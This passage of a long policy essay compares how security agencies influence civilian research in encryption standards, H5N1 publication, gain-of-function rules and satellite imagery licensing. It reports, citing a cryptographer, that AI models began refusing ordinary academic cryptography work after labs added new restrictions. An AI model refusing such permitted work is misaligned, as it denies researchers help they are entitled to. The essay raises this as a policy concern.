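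Bernstein also challenged the Commerce rules and won again. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 in his favour, finding that officials had too much discretion and applicants had too little protection against delay. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, allowing companies to export products with keys of any length to most private customers after a technical review. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the new rules.

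Litigation was only one reason for the change. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so American firms lost business under the controls while anyone determined to get strong encryption still could. The controls also did lasting damage at home. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

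A National Research Council committee examined encryption policy as a whole in 1996. Thirteen of its 16 members received security clearances and classified briefings. They concluded that the classified material was not essential to the main policy arguments and that the public could reasonably debate encryption without it. After the briefings they still recommended looser controls, although security agencies often say that outsiders would think differently if they knew the secrets.

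### Choosing standards in public

NIST has best countered suspicion by letting outsiders design its standards. In the late 1990s it held an open competition to replace the Data Encryption Standard and chose a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. In 2016 it invited proposals for post-quantum cryptography, received 82, and accepted 69 as complete.

Entrants published their methods, and everyone else tried to break them. This worked well, though it sometimes took a long time to expose flaws in candidates that a closed committee might have approved. In February 2022, Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, one of the finalists for digital signatures, with a weekend of computing on a laptop. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core.

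NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024. The most widely used are ML-KEM, with which two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which makes digital signatures. In simplified form, ML-KEM has the user publish a grid of numbers *A* and a result *b*, where

*b* = *As* + *e*

Here *s* is the secret, *e* is a set of small random errors, and all arithmetic wraps round at 3,329. Anyone could find *s* with ordinary algebra if there were no errors, but with them every published method is far too slow to threaten ML-KEM in practice, even on a quantum computer. The designers gave *A* a regular pattern to keep keys short, and cryptographers call the underlying problem a structured lattice problem.

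An open competition makes it much harder to plant a weakness, because the designers come from many countries and have to explain their choices. But it does not rule out influence over the final decision. NIST consulted the NSA during the competition but insisted that it made the decisions itself. Bernstein, who had helped design several entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of those contacts. Even so, someone who distrusts the NSA can examine ML-KEM directly, whereas nobody could examine how the NSA had picked *P* and *Q*.

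### The NSA's suite and its deadlines

The NSA takes its list of algorithms for national security systems largely from NIST's standards. It announced the current list, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), in September 2022. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that for general use the suite allows only ML-KEM and ML-DSA with their largest key sizes. NIST lets civilian agencies use smaller ones. Civilian and national security systems therefore rely on the same mathematics with different safety margins, so the NSA would also harm its own systems if it left a flaw in the civilian standard.

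The national security side has less time than the civilian side to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography. Under the timetable in the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, new commercial products for national security systems must support CNSA 2.0 by 2027, and agencies are to phase out older equipment by 2030. The rule for new purchases takes effect on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

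President Trump sped up the civilian side in June 2026. His executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), made it policy to move federal systems to NIST's post-quantum standards and to help the owners of critical infrastructure do the same. Two days later, the White House budget director issued instructions to agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), agencies must protect keys on their most important systems by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031.

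### The week of 2 December 2026

Two separate sets of discoveries became public within a few days, and many people confused them. On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack on certain structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind the new standards. It had first shown the results to the US government and to outside cryptographers. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that those cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices but had no practical consequences today.

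The other discoveries remain secret. On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's explanation that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. The NSA said the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

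The same day, the NSA issued a calmer joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect critical infrastructure. The agencies said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. They did not name any algorithms or companies. That day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for a faster transition.

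The warning and the reassurance can both be right. Replacing encryption takes years, and adversaries are already storing messages to read later, so a government may need to hurry even if no bank account is at immediate risk. But hearing both at once did little to help the people who had to decide how much money to spend and how quickly.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms "currently in use", and was separate from Anthropic's lattice research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He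 referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

The companies identified themselves on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", but they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Both companies moved the replacement of their own encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

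They named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also gave no date for publishing the details. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks.

The US government heard first ("promptly", according to the companies), and officials then helped decide what to disclose and when. Britain's security agency heard through intelligence channels. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on 2 December that his firm had been briefed, so at least one company outside the two laboratories also knew something before the public did. Most other users of encryption learned there was a problem only when the NSA announced it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic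 say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, notes that the *Financial Times* had linked the warning to the companies' unreleased models two days before they confirmed it.

Whitehouse called the discovery of the weaknesses new, but the NSA does not publish what its codebreakers can do. As Soghoian points out, only people with access to classified information could say whether the agency already knew about them.

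### What different users were told to do

The NSA told operators of national security systems to list the public-key methods they use, deal with equipment that nobody can update, and move web services to a newer security protocol. It also told them to find and remove several methods it does not approve, including some that protect ordinary websites and sign software. Matishak and Martin report that operators who could not yet upgrade might use larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

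This guidance was public, but a civilian reader would have had trouble interpreting it. The NSA did not say that the methods on its removal list were broken, and it had not approved any of them for national security systems. A hospital using one of them could not tell whether the NSA was enforcing an old rule or hinting at a new danger.

Civilian federal agencies had to wait another day for advice from their own standards body, NIST, which posted a statement at 5.33 p.m. on 3 December (NIST, 2026). Soghoian summarises it as an instruction to speed up the transition aggressively, starting with high-risk and critical systems. NIST said it was reassessing its older standards and would soon publish a timetable for retiring them earlier. It named no algorithms and did not link to the statement from its home page or news pages.

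NIST also said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian thinks this refers to the published lattice work. If so, NIST said nothing directly about the secret findings. It may not have known enough to comment, or it may have known and been unable to say so. Either would be a poor position for the body responsible for the civilian standards, and the public can't tell which is true.

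British advice distinguished more clearly between users. In a statement, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne urged organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex technology to move faster. Otto quotes him as recommending "a measured approach" for most others. Whitehouse said that people need not worry about the security of their bank accounts and would get the new encryption through automatic updates. He said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The NCSC left its migration timetable unchanged but insisted that the dates were not optional.

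The NCSC's example shows that part of an intelligence agency can sometimes explain things to civilians better than a civilian regulator can. But the NCSC could reassure people only by asking them to trust a judgment whose basis it would not reveal. NIST had been trying for a decade to make such trust unnecessary through its public competition.

### The case for withholding the details

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the maker, wait a few weeks or months for a repair and then publish. A flaw in the mathematics of a common encryption method is harder to repair because companies have built the method into payment terminals, cars and industrial equipment, some of which will stay in service for many years. Publishing an attack now would give it to criminals and foreign governments long before the owners could replace all the affected equipment.

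Publication could also expose encrypted messages that an adversary has already recorded, because switching to a better encryption method protects only messages sent afterward. Each year that publication is delayed, some of the secrets in the recorded messages lose their value.

*AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a report by the news site Axios that American intelligence officials feared China might steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. Axios also reported that this concern had led the NSA to issue its warning sooner than the companies expected.

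These reasons support keeping a working attack secret for a while, but they are weaker support for secrecy without an end date. Every capable rival already knows from the announcement that there is something to find, and Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". The longer the details stay secret, the more likely it is that an attacker has them and defenders don't.

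The NSA's conflict of interest also matters here, because while the weaknesses remain secret, its codebreakers might be able to use them against foreign targets. There is no public evidence that they are doing so, and the agency's urgent call to replace the affected systems suggests that its defensive side prevailed. The US has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for intelligence use. The NSA runs the secretariat for this process, and the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, takes part. If officials stated publicly that they had put these findings through the process, even without giving details, outsiders would have some reason to believe that someone had argued for civilian users.

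### Goldwasser's case for open research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts much of the argument for caution. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she welcomes closer cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use. She objects to equating a delay in publishing a discovery with slowing down discovery itself.

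Goldwasser argues that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research and attempts by rivals to break one another's work. People trust a method because it has survived those attempts, so stopping the attempts would leave the flaws in place and remove the reason for trust. She also does not think that a few laboratories, or one country, can contain a mathematical discovery, because an adversary could make the same one independently. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. *Fortune* disclosed this beside her article.

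The history supports her. Outsiders found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG while the government was still recommending it, and outsiders broke Rainbow and SIKE before many people depended on them. These cases are less helpful for deciding how long to withhold a practical attack on a method that billions of people already use, because none of them involved one. Anthropic's conduct up to 5 December fits her distinction fairly well, since the company published the lattice research, which was safe to discuss, and withheld the findings that might not be.

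Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their joint statement to explain why they test their models for the ability to break encryption. By then, the government was already trying to restrict that research. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that the NSA had asked the laboratories to pause the research and confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. On 6 December Reuters reported that the research had stopped, and that the NSA had proposed rules for resuming it, including security clearances and a "first look" at any findings, according to Soghoian. Mowshowitz reports that Google had paused too.

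In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, a commentary for a technology policy think tank, Castro (2026) warns that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, is more worried about universities. He writes that AI models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic work that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier, and that Anthropic has announced sweeping new limits on using its models for cryptography. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the restrictions could give the NSA the control over independent research that it has sought at various times for half a century.

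The NSA has sought early access to cryptography research before. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publishing them. Academics could ignore that request and still do their research with pencil and paper, but they have less choice if the best tools belong to a few companies that have agreed to the NSA's terms.

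Existing protections for researchers don't deal well with a company restricting its own AI model at the government's request. Reagan's directive on fundamental research covers federally funded work at universities and laboratories, not a private company's decision about what its model will answer. Bernstein's lawsuit succeeded, for a time, because the government had required a licence that a judge could strike down. An academic who loses access to a company's model may have no government order to challenge.

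## Pathogen research and the decision to publish

In 2011 and 2012, American officials considered whether two research groups should publish dangerous results they already had about bird flu. This question was narrower than the dispute over AI and encryption, which is partly about whether researchers should look for dangerous results at all.

Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin each altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily between people. Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group sent one to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research,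 had paid for both studies.

### The board's first answer

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. The board, created in 2004, is a committee of experts that advises NIH, the health department and other agencies on research that others could misuse. It has no power to stop publication. It sent its recommendations on the two papers to the NIH director and the health secretary (NSABB, 2012), and the health department then consulted the rest of the government.

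In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would help someone repeat the work. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why. Members considered the main finding important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Health officials needed that warning, but publishing the methods openly might help somebody make such a virus on purpose. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, mentions a second worry, that the viruses might escape by accident.

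The board could only ask for limits on publication. Under NSDD-189, Reagan's directive on fundamental research, the government's way to restrict such results was to classify them, and no one had classified these.

### Why nobody could share a redacted paper

Redaction was appealing because most readers of *Science* and *Nature* had no need to make the virus, but some people did need the full text. A laboratory that tests sick poultry, for instance, might want to know which mutations to look for. The board's plan therefore required a way to give the missing details only to those people, and no such system existed.

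The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) acknowledged that creating a system to share withheld details with selected recipients raised complex questions, many of them legal. Export control was probably among the hardest. If researchers had agreed to withhold a methods section, it might have lost the usual exemption for open research, and sending it to a health ministry in a country with bird flu could then have required a licence. Someone would also have had to decide which laboratories qualified and find a way to stop them passing the details on.

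Countries where the virus was common might also have resented the arrangement. Indonesia had already withheld flu samples from the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2007, in a dispute over who benefited from them. The board feared that other governments would see the United States as withholding information useful for public health and would cooperate less.

The information had also begun to spread. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and editors, reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts.

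Redaction would have suited the British quantum review better than it suits a scientific paper. Readers can usually follow a policy report's recommendations without the secret details behind them. Scientists need a paper's methods to check or build on its results, so removing them takes away much of the paper's value.

### The reversal in March 2012

The WHO held a meeting on the two studies in February 2012, where the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. The WHO then advised full publication, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

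The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. It questioned the authors and heard from flu experts, journal editors and officials. Its remit also included a classified security briefing. All 18 voting members recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once some scientific points had been clarified.

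The majority concluded that neither revised paper would enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. It also gave more weight to the benefits than the board had in December. New evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild suggested that knowing the mutations could help countries monitor outbreaks and choose vaccines.

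The six dissenters thought someone could directly misuse Fouchier's paper because it described viruses that spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, since existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread, and strains in nature might not evolve as the laboratory ones had.

The board therefore split mainly over what the experiments had shown, and much less over the principle. The majority wrote that the paper should leave out details that would enable someone to build a virus with both properties. If the dissenters had persuaded six more members that Fouchier's paper contained such details, the board might well have voted the other way.

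Kawaoka thought the board had changed its mind because it better understood what the work meant for public health. The lack of a system for sharing a redacted paper probably mattered as well. Members on both sides said such a system was critically needed, and the board urged the government to create it quickly.

The health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

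The board considered security evidence that it could not publish, but still released the votes, the majority's reasons and the minority's objections. This is a useful precedent for other civilian bodies, including the British quantum council, because it shows that a committee can consider secret evidence and publish most of its reasoning.

### The Dutch export licence

Dutch officials told Fouchier that he also needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, because doing so would be an export of controlled technology under the EU's dual-use rules. No European government had previously required one for a scientific manuscript.

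Besides basic research, the rules exempted information already in the public domain. Fouchier needed a licence to send the paper to *Science*, but once the journal had published it, anyone could send it anywhere without one.

CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes Fouchier as saying his group would "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript". He later applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that publishing without a licence could have led to up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

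Erasmus went to court to establish that it had never needed the licence. On 20 September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* summarises two of the court's reasons: courts should read exceptions to export controls strictly, and scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic research.

An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015. The judges held that Erasmus had no case, because it had asked for a licence and received it, and that the lower court should not have heard the matter. Their decision did not rest on a disagreement about basic research, so scientists did not get a clear answer. The government lost a ruling in its favour, but Dutch officials still considered their approach vindicated.

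A scientist who wants to test the rule must now either apply for a licence, which might end the case before it starts, or publish without one and risk prosecution, and most will presumably apply.

The case prompted the Dutch government to consider who should make these judgments. According to slides on the dispute from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), Dutch departments agreed to develop a common biosecurity policy, and the science ministry asked the Royal Academy how dual-use research should be assessed and by whom. An export licensing office is an odd place to make these judgments, because its officials see a manuscript only after the experiment is over, when a scientist is about to send it abroad.

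### American rules from 2012 to 2025

NSABB had long argued that the government should identify risky research before anyone had a manuscript ready. The US published its first policy on "dual-use research of concern" in March 2012, in the same week as the board's meeting. The policy required federal funders to check their own projects for seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

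In February 2013 the government issued two more documents, one of them a draft policy for universities. Flu researchers had just ended a voluntary halt to work on H5N1, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The final policy, announced in Federal Register (2014), made universities the first reviewers because they know best what happens in their own laboratories. Universities also have an interest in keeping their grants, so the funder reviewed the cases they identified.

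In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for some experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, once the health department had a process for reviewing such proposals before NIH could fund them.

These overlapping policies left gaps. In 2022, Boston University scientists drew criticism for making a hybrid Covid virus. University officials said the study had no federal funding and so was not subject to the rules, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

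In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the policies into one with two categories. Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern, which is work whose results someone could readily misuse. Category 2 covered work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, where scientists might create one able to cause a pandemic. NIH said Category 1 would cover many more pathogens than before. COGR, an association of research universities, warned of substantial new burdens on scientists and administrators.

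Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus in Zimmer and Mueller (2024), a *New York Times* report. He thought it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects under review.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. NIH gave its grant-holders until 30 June to find any such projects in their laboratories (NIH, 2025).

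The White House missed its deadline for the detailed policy by almost 11 months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. Meanwhile, scientists were under a suspension without the policy meant to explain it.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. To fall under the ban, a project must meet two tests. First, it must aim at, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening the protection that vaccines give or bringing back an extinct pathogen. Second, it must be able to cause serious harm to society.

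Agencies may still fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research after a new review. The lead scientist first judges whether the project might qualify and signs a statement recording that judgment. A university committee of at least five experts weighs the risks and benefits and helps write a safety plan, and a named university official certifies the application. The funder checks these judgments and sends doubtful projects to a single government review board, which should normally reply within 90 days.

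The main change since 2012 is in who reviews a project after the scientist has flagged it:

| Policy | University | Funder | Department or central board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Helps plan safeguards | Finds and reviews risky projects | No routine role |
| 2014 | Reviews first | Reviews the university's findings and safety plan | No routine role |
| 2024, Category 1 | Reviews first | Reviews the findings and safety plan | No routine role |
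| 2024, Category 2 | Reviews first | Refers the proposal | Department reviews it before funding |
| 2026, "potential" cases | Reviews first and writes a safety plan with the scientist | Refers the proposal and makes the final decision | Government board makes a recommendation |

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has said that funding agencies will no longer assess their own work, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. This is only partly true. The board is independent of any one funder, but the funding agencies set it up together, government officials sit on it, and it can only make recommendations.

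National security bodies have a formal role in the new system. The board must include experts in law enforcement and national security, and intelligence and defence agencies must have a chance to share what they know. Security can also be a reason to approve research faster. Agency heads can request a review within 30 days for work that is "critical to national security", after consulting the president's science and security advisers.

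The system is not due to be complete until 2027. Funders had until mid-October to set up the board and until mid-November to issue guidance to universities, which have until mid-January to establish their committees. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, kept projects the agency had already suspended on hold until it set its own requirements. In September, NIH's policy page still described those projects as paused.

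### What the American rules leave out

The 2026 policy works mainly through federal funding, which limits its reach. A company that takes no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, though ignoring it could hurt the company's chances of getting federal funding later. A university that takes federal funds must identify any privately funded projects of this kind and report them each year, but the policy does not forbid them. The government will treat these reports as business secrets where appropriate, so the public may never learn what they contain.

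The White House acknowledged that stopping all such work would require new legislation. Private laboratories do have to follow the Select Agent regulations, which apply to dozens of listed pathogens and toxins regardless of who pays for the research. Federal inspectors visit registered laboratories, and the FBI helps vet the staff. The new policy was meant to move beyond list-based controls like these, which might not cover a newly dangerous pathogen.

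The policy does not exempt classified work. It applies to every federal agency that conducts or funds life sciences research, which on a plain reading includes the military's laboratories. But outsiders will have trouble checking whether it works there. The board must publish its recommendations every year but leave out anything that might compromise national security, which would probably include classified projects. Treaty and criminal law already ban work on biological weapons, so the uncertainty is mostly about defensive research, which can involve some of the same experiments.

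Other countries make their own rules. The US will no longer fund life sciences research in "countries of concern", and American agencies must check the safety standards of laboratories they support elsewhere. This gives the US government some influence over laboratories like Fouchier's, which received American money, but much less over those funded entirely by their own governments.

Research done only on computers is also mostly exempt, even if it involves designing a new pathogen, unless it has links to a country or institution of concern. The policy applies once someone plans to make the design in a laboratory. A White House group is to monitor the overlap between biology and AI, and governments separately test AI models for dangerous biological knowledge.

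### Publish, redact, classify or refuse to fund

A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment only before it happens, or at least before its riskiest stage. Refusing is the only option that prevents accidents as well as misuse, because the laboratory never makes the pathogen. But researchers lose what they would have learned from the experiment, and another funder may pay for it anyway.

Classification works best before research starts, when scientists can still decide whether to work under its restrictions. Classifying the bird flu papers in late 2011 would have been almost useless, because a U.S. secrecy order would not have bound a Dutch hospital, and many people who had seen the results had no American security clearance.

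A paper can be redacted after it is drafted, but only before too many people have read it. The authors and the journal have to agree, and someone must be able to send the missing details to those who need them. NSABB asked for a system to share such details in 2012. Under the 2026 policy, which replaced all the earlier ones, scientists may have to warn a journal before submitting a paper, and journals "could consider" a stricter review, but editors still have no official way to share a withheld method safely.

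Full publication is possible at any stage and is the only irreversible option. By the time the board met in March 2012, NIH had already paid for the work, classification was impractical, and no system existed to support redaction. The board could have advised against publishing Fouchier's paper at all, as six members wanted, but copies would still have existed. The majority had good arguments for publication, but also few workable alternatives.

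This helps explain why every American policy since then has focused on the earlier stages. But reviewers know least about an experiment before it begins.

### Do vague rules deter useful research?

Many scientists fear that the new policy will stop research that poses little danger. ASM (2026), the main American society of microbiologists, complained that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high and the line between banned and "potential" research is ambiguous. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

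The policy bans projects with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires review of those that "could potentially" produce one. It treats an outcome as a real possibility if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood", but nobody has said how likely an outcome must be to move a project from one group to the next. The policy also allows "potential" research after review, yet defines the safety plan for such research as "not a plan on how to allow" it, which leaves the plan's purpose unclear.

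In the *Science* report, which 虎嗅网 translated, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, made the more basic objection that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will show, which is why they do it. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) also quotes Gronvall as saying that the policy seems intended "to put a chill" on infectious disease research in general.

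Some evidence already supports this fear. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, examined the more than 40 grants that NIH suspended in 2025 and found that at least 22 concerned tuberculosis. The disease kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so a laboratory strain is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH also halted some antibody research that did not use dangerous pathogens directly. A senior NIH official had flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension.

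The penalties may push universities to be more cautious than the government intends. The review board can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is safe, but there is no matching check on over-reporting. A cautious university will report anything doubtful or advise its scientists to study something else. Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* made a similar argument about earlier proposals, warning that some of the avoided projects could be crucial.

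Supporters of strict rules reply that an accident in one laboratory could harm people around the world, a risk the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* sets out in its account of the debate. They argue that the researcher who hopes to publish should therefore not be the only judge. A precise list would also miss pathogens and techniques that nobody had thought of when officials wrote it. The government says in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it does not intend to impede research or its publication. The policy also allows for vaccines and treatments, and reviewers must weigh those benefits.

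This is a good case for having outside reviewers and judging research by its possible consequences, but a weaker defence of the current wording. Even Lipsitch, who wants tighter controls, told Reardon that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The review board could fix much of this by publishing anonymised examples of projects it had approved, changed and rejected, with reasons. These would guide scientists better than a definition does, and outsiders could see whether the board was stopping dangerous experiments or mostly delaying tuberculosis research.

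## Satellite imagery licences that security agencies help to decide

American security officials have more power over satellite imaging than over pathogen research. A civilian office licenses companies that sell satellite images, but the defence secretary can have conditions added to a licence. Because the office and security officials work on the same licence, neither can easily assume that the other is dealing with security. The risks are that security officials take over the civilian office's decision or restrict images without using the licence.

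### Who needs sharp pictures

The sharpness of a satellite picture depends on its ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car is a smudge about two pixels long at 2 metres per pixel, but at 0.4 metres it is about 11 pixels long, and an analyst has a fair chance of telling it from a van.

Farmers use satellite images to find dry or diseased patches in a field. They need frequent images, but pixels several metres wide are often enough. Journalists usually need sharper images. *Blind Spots (2026)*, an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes how news organisations used commercial images in the first days of the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CNN showed a wrecked operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon gave details. Several outlets showed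 that the US had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people, which the Pentagon at first disputed.

Armed forces want the same pictures. The US military has bought commercial images of suspected drug-smuggling airstrips and of the Chinese fleet, as Novelly (2026) reported in *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips*. An enemy can buy them too, and a picture that shows reporters the damage to a base also shows the attacker whether its missile hit. Age also matters, because a two-week-old image of a parked aircraft is a poor guide for a missile, but a reporter can still use it to check what happened.

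### How a company gets a licence

The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space. For imaging satellites, the US Congress gave this job to the commerce secretary in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992. The secretary delegated it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a civilian agency.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sets out how a company gets a licence. The company describes its satellite, including how sharp its images will be and how much ground it can cover in an hour. NOAA has seven days to consult the defence and state departments and decide whether the application is complete. It then has 60 days to grant or refuse the licence. If it misses that deadline, the company can demand a licence, and NOAA must grant it within three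 days unless the company agrees to wait or NOAA has specific, credible evidence that the company will break the rules.

The same test applies from the start, since NOAA must presume that an applicant will comply. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), which explains the rule, states that the agency cannot refuse a licence because of what a satellite can do or any risk to national security. Security officials who object to a satellite therefore have to seek conditions on its use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, can refuse a licence on security grounds.

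A 2017 agreement between the departments governs disputes about licence conditions. An operating committee of officials first tries to settle them. If it fails, its chair drafts a licence, and any department has five working days to take the matter to a committee of assistant secretaries. The dispute can then go to under secretaries, to Cabinet secretaries and finally to the White House, where advisers can refer it to the president. Each of the two higher committees has 11 working days to produce a new draft. The Cabinet secretaries have 10 working days to talk, and the White House aims to finish in three weeks.

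A dispute that used all the time allowed would last about 12 weeks, longer than the 60 days NOAA has to decide. The rule overrides the agreement where they conflict, so a company could presumably demand its licence while officials were still arguing. But every draft during the dispute must include the conditions that the defence or state department considers necessary. The commerce secretary has to escalate the dispute, and those conditions stay unless someone higher up removes them.

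### Shutter control

The government can also order companies to stop taking or selling certain images for a time. Such an order is formally called a limited-operations directive, but people in the industry call it shutter control. Either the defence secretary must decide that national security requires it, or the secretary of state must decide that foreign policy does, and neither can delegate the decision. The order should cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary. Officials are also supposed to consider milder measures, such as delaying or blurring the images.

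A commerce secretary who disagrees with the order must still impose it on the companies immediately. The secretary can complain to the White House at the same time, and officials then try to resolve the disagreement within seven working days.

According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. Other customers lost access much as they would have under an order, but the satellite's owner was paid and had little reason to object.

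### Three tiers based on the competition

Licence conditions made more sense when few other countries had good imaging satellites. In 2006, NOAA counted 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and foreign companies and governments had put into operation or planned more than 250 further systems. American radar satellites could not produce images sharper than 0.5 metres, while some foreign companies were selling images at 0.24 metres. NOAA concluded that its limits were holding back American companies without keeping the images from anyone, and might have encouraged some companies to set up abroad.

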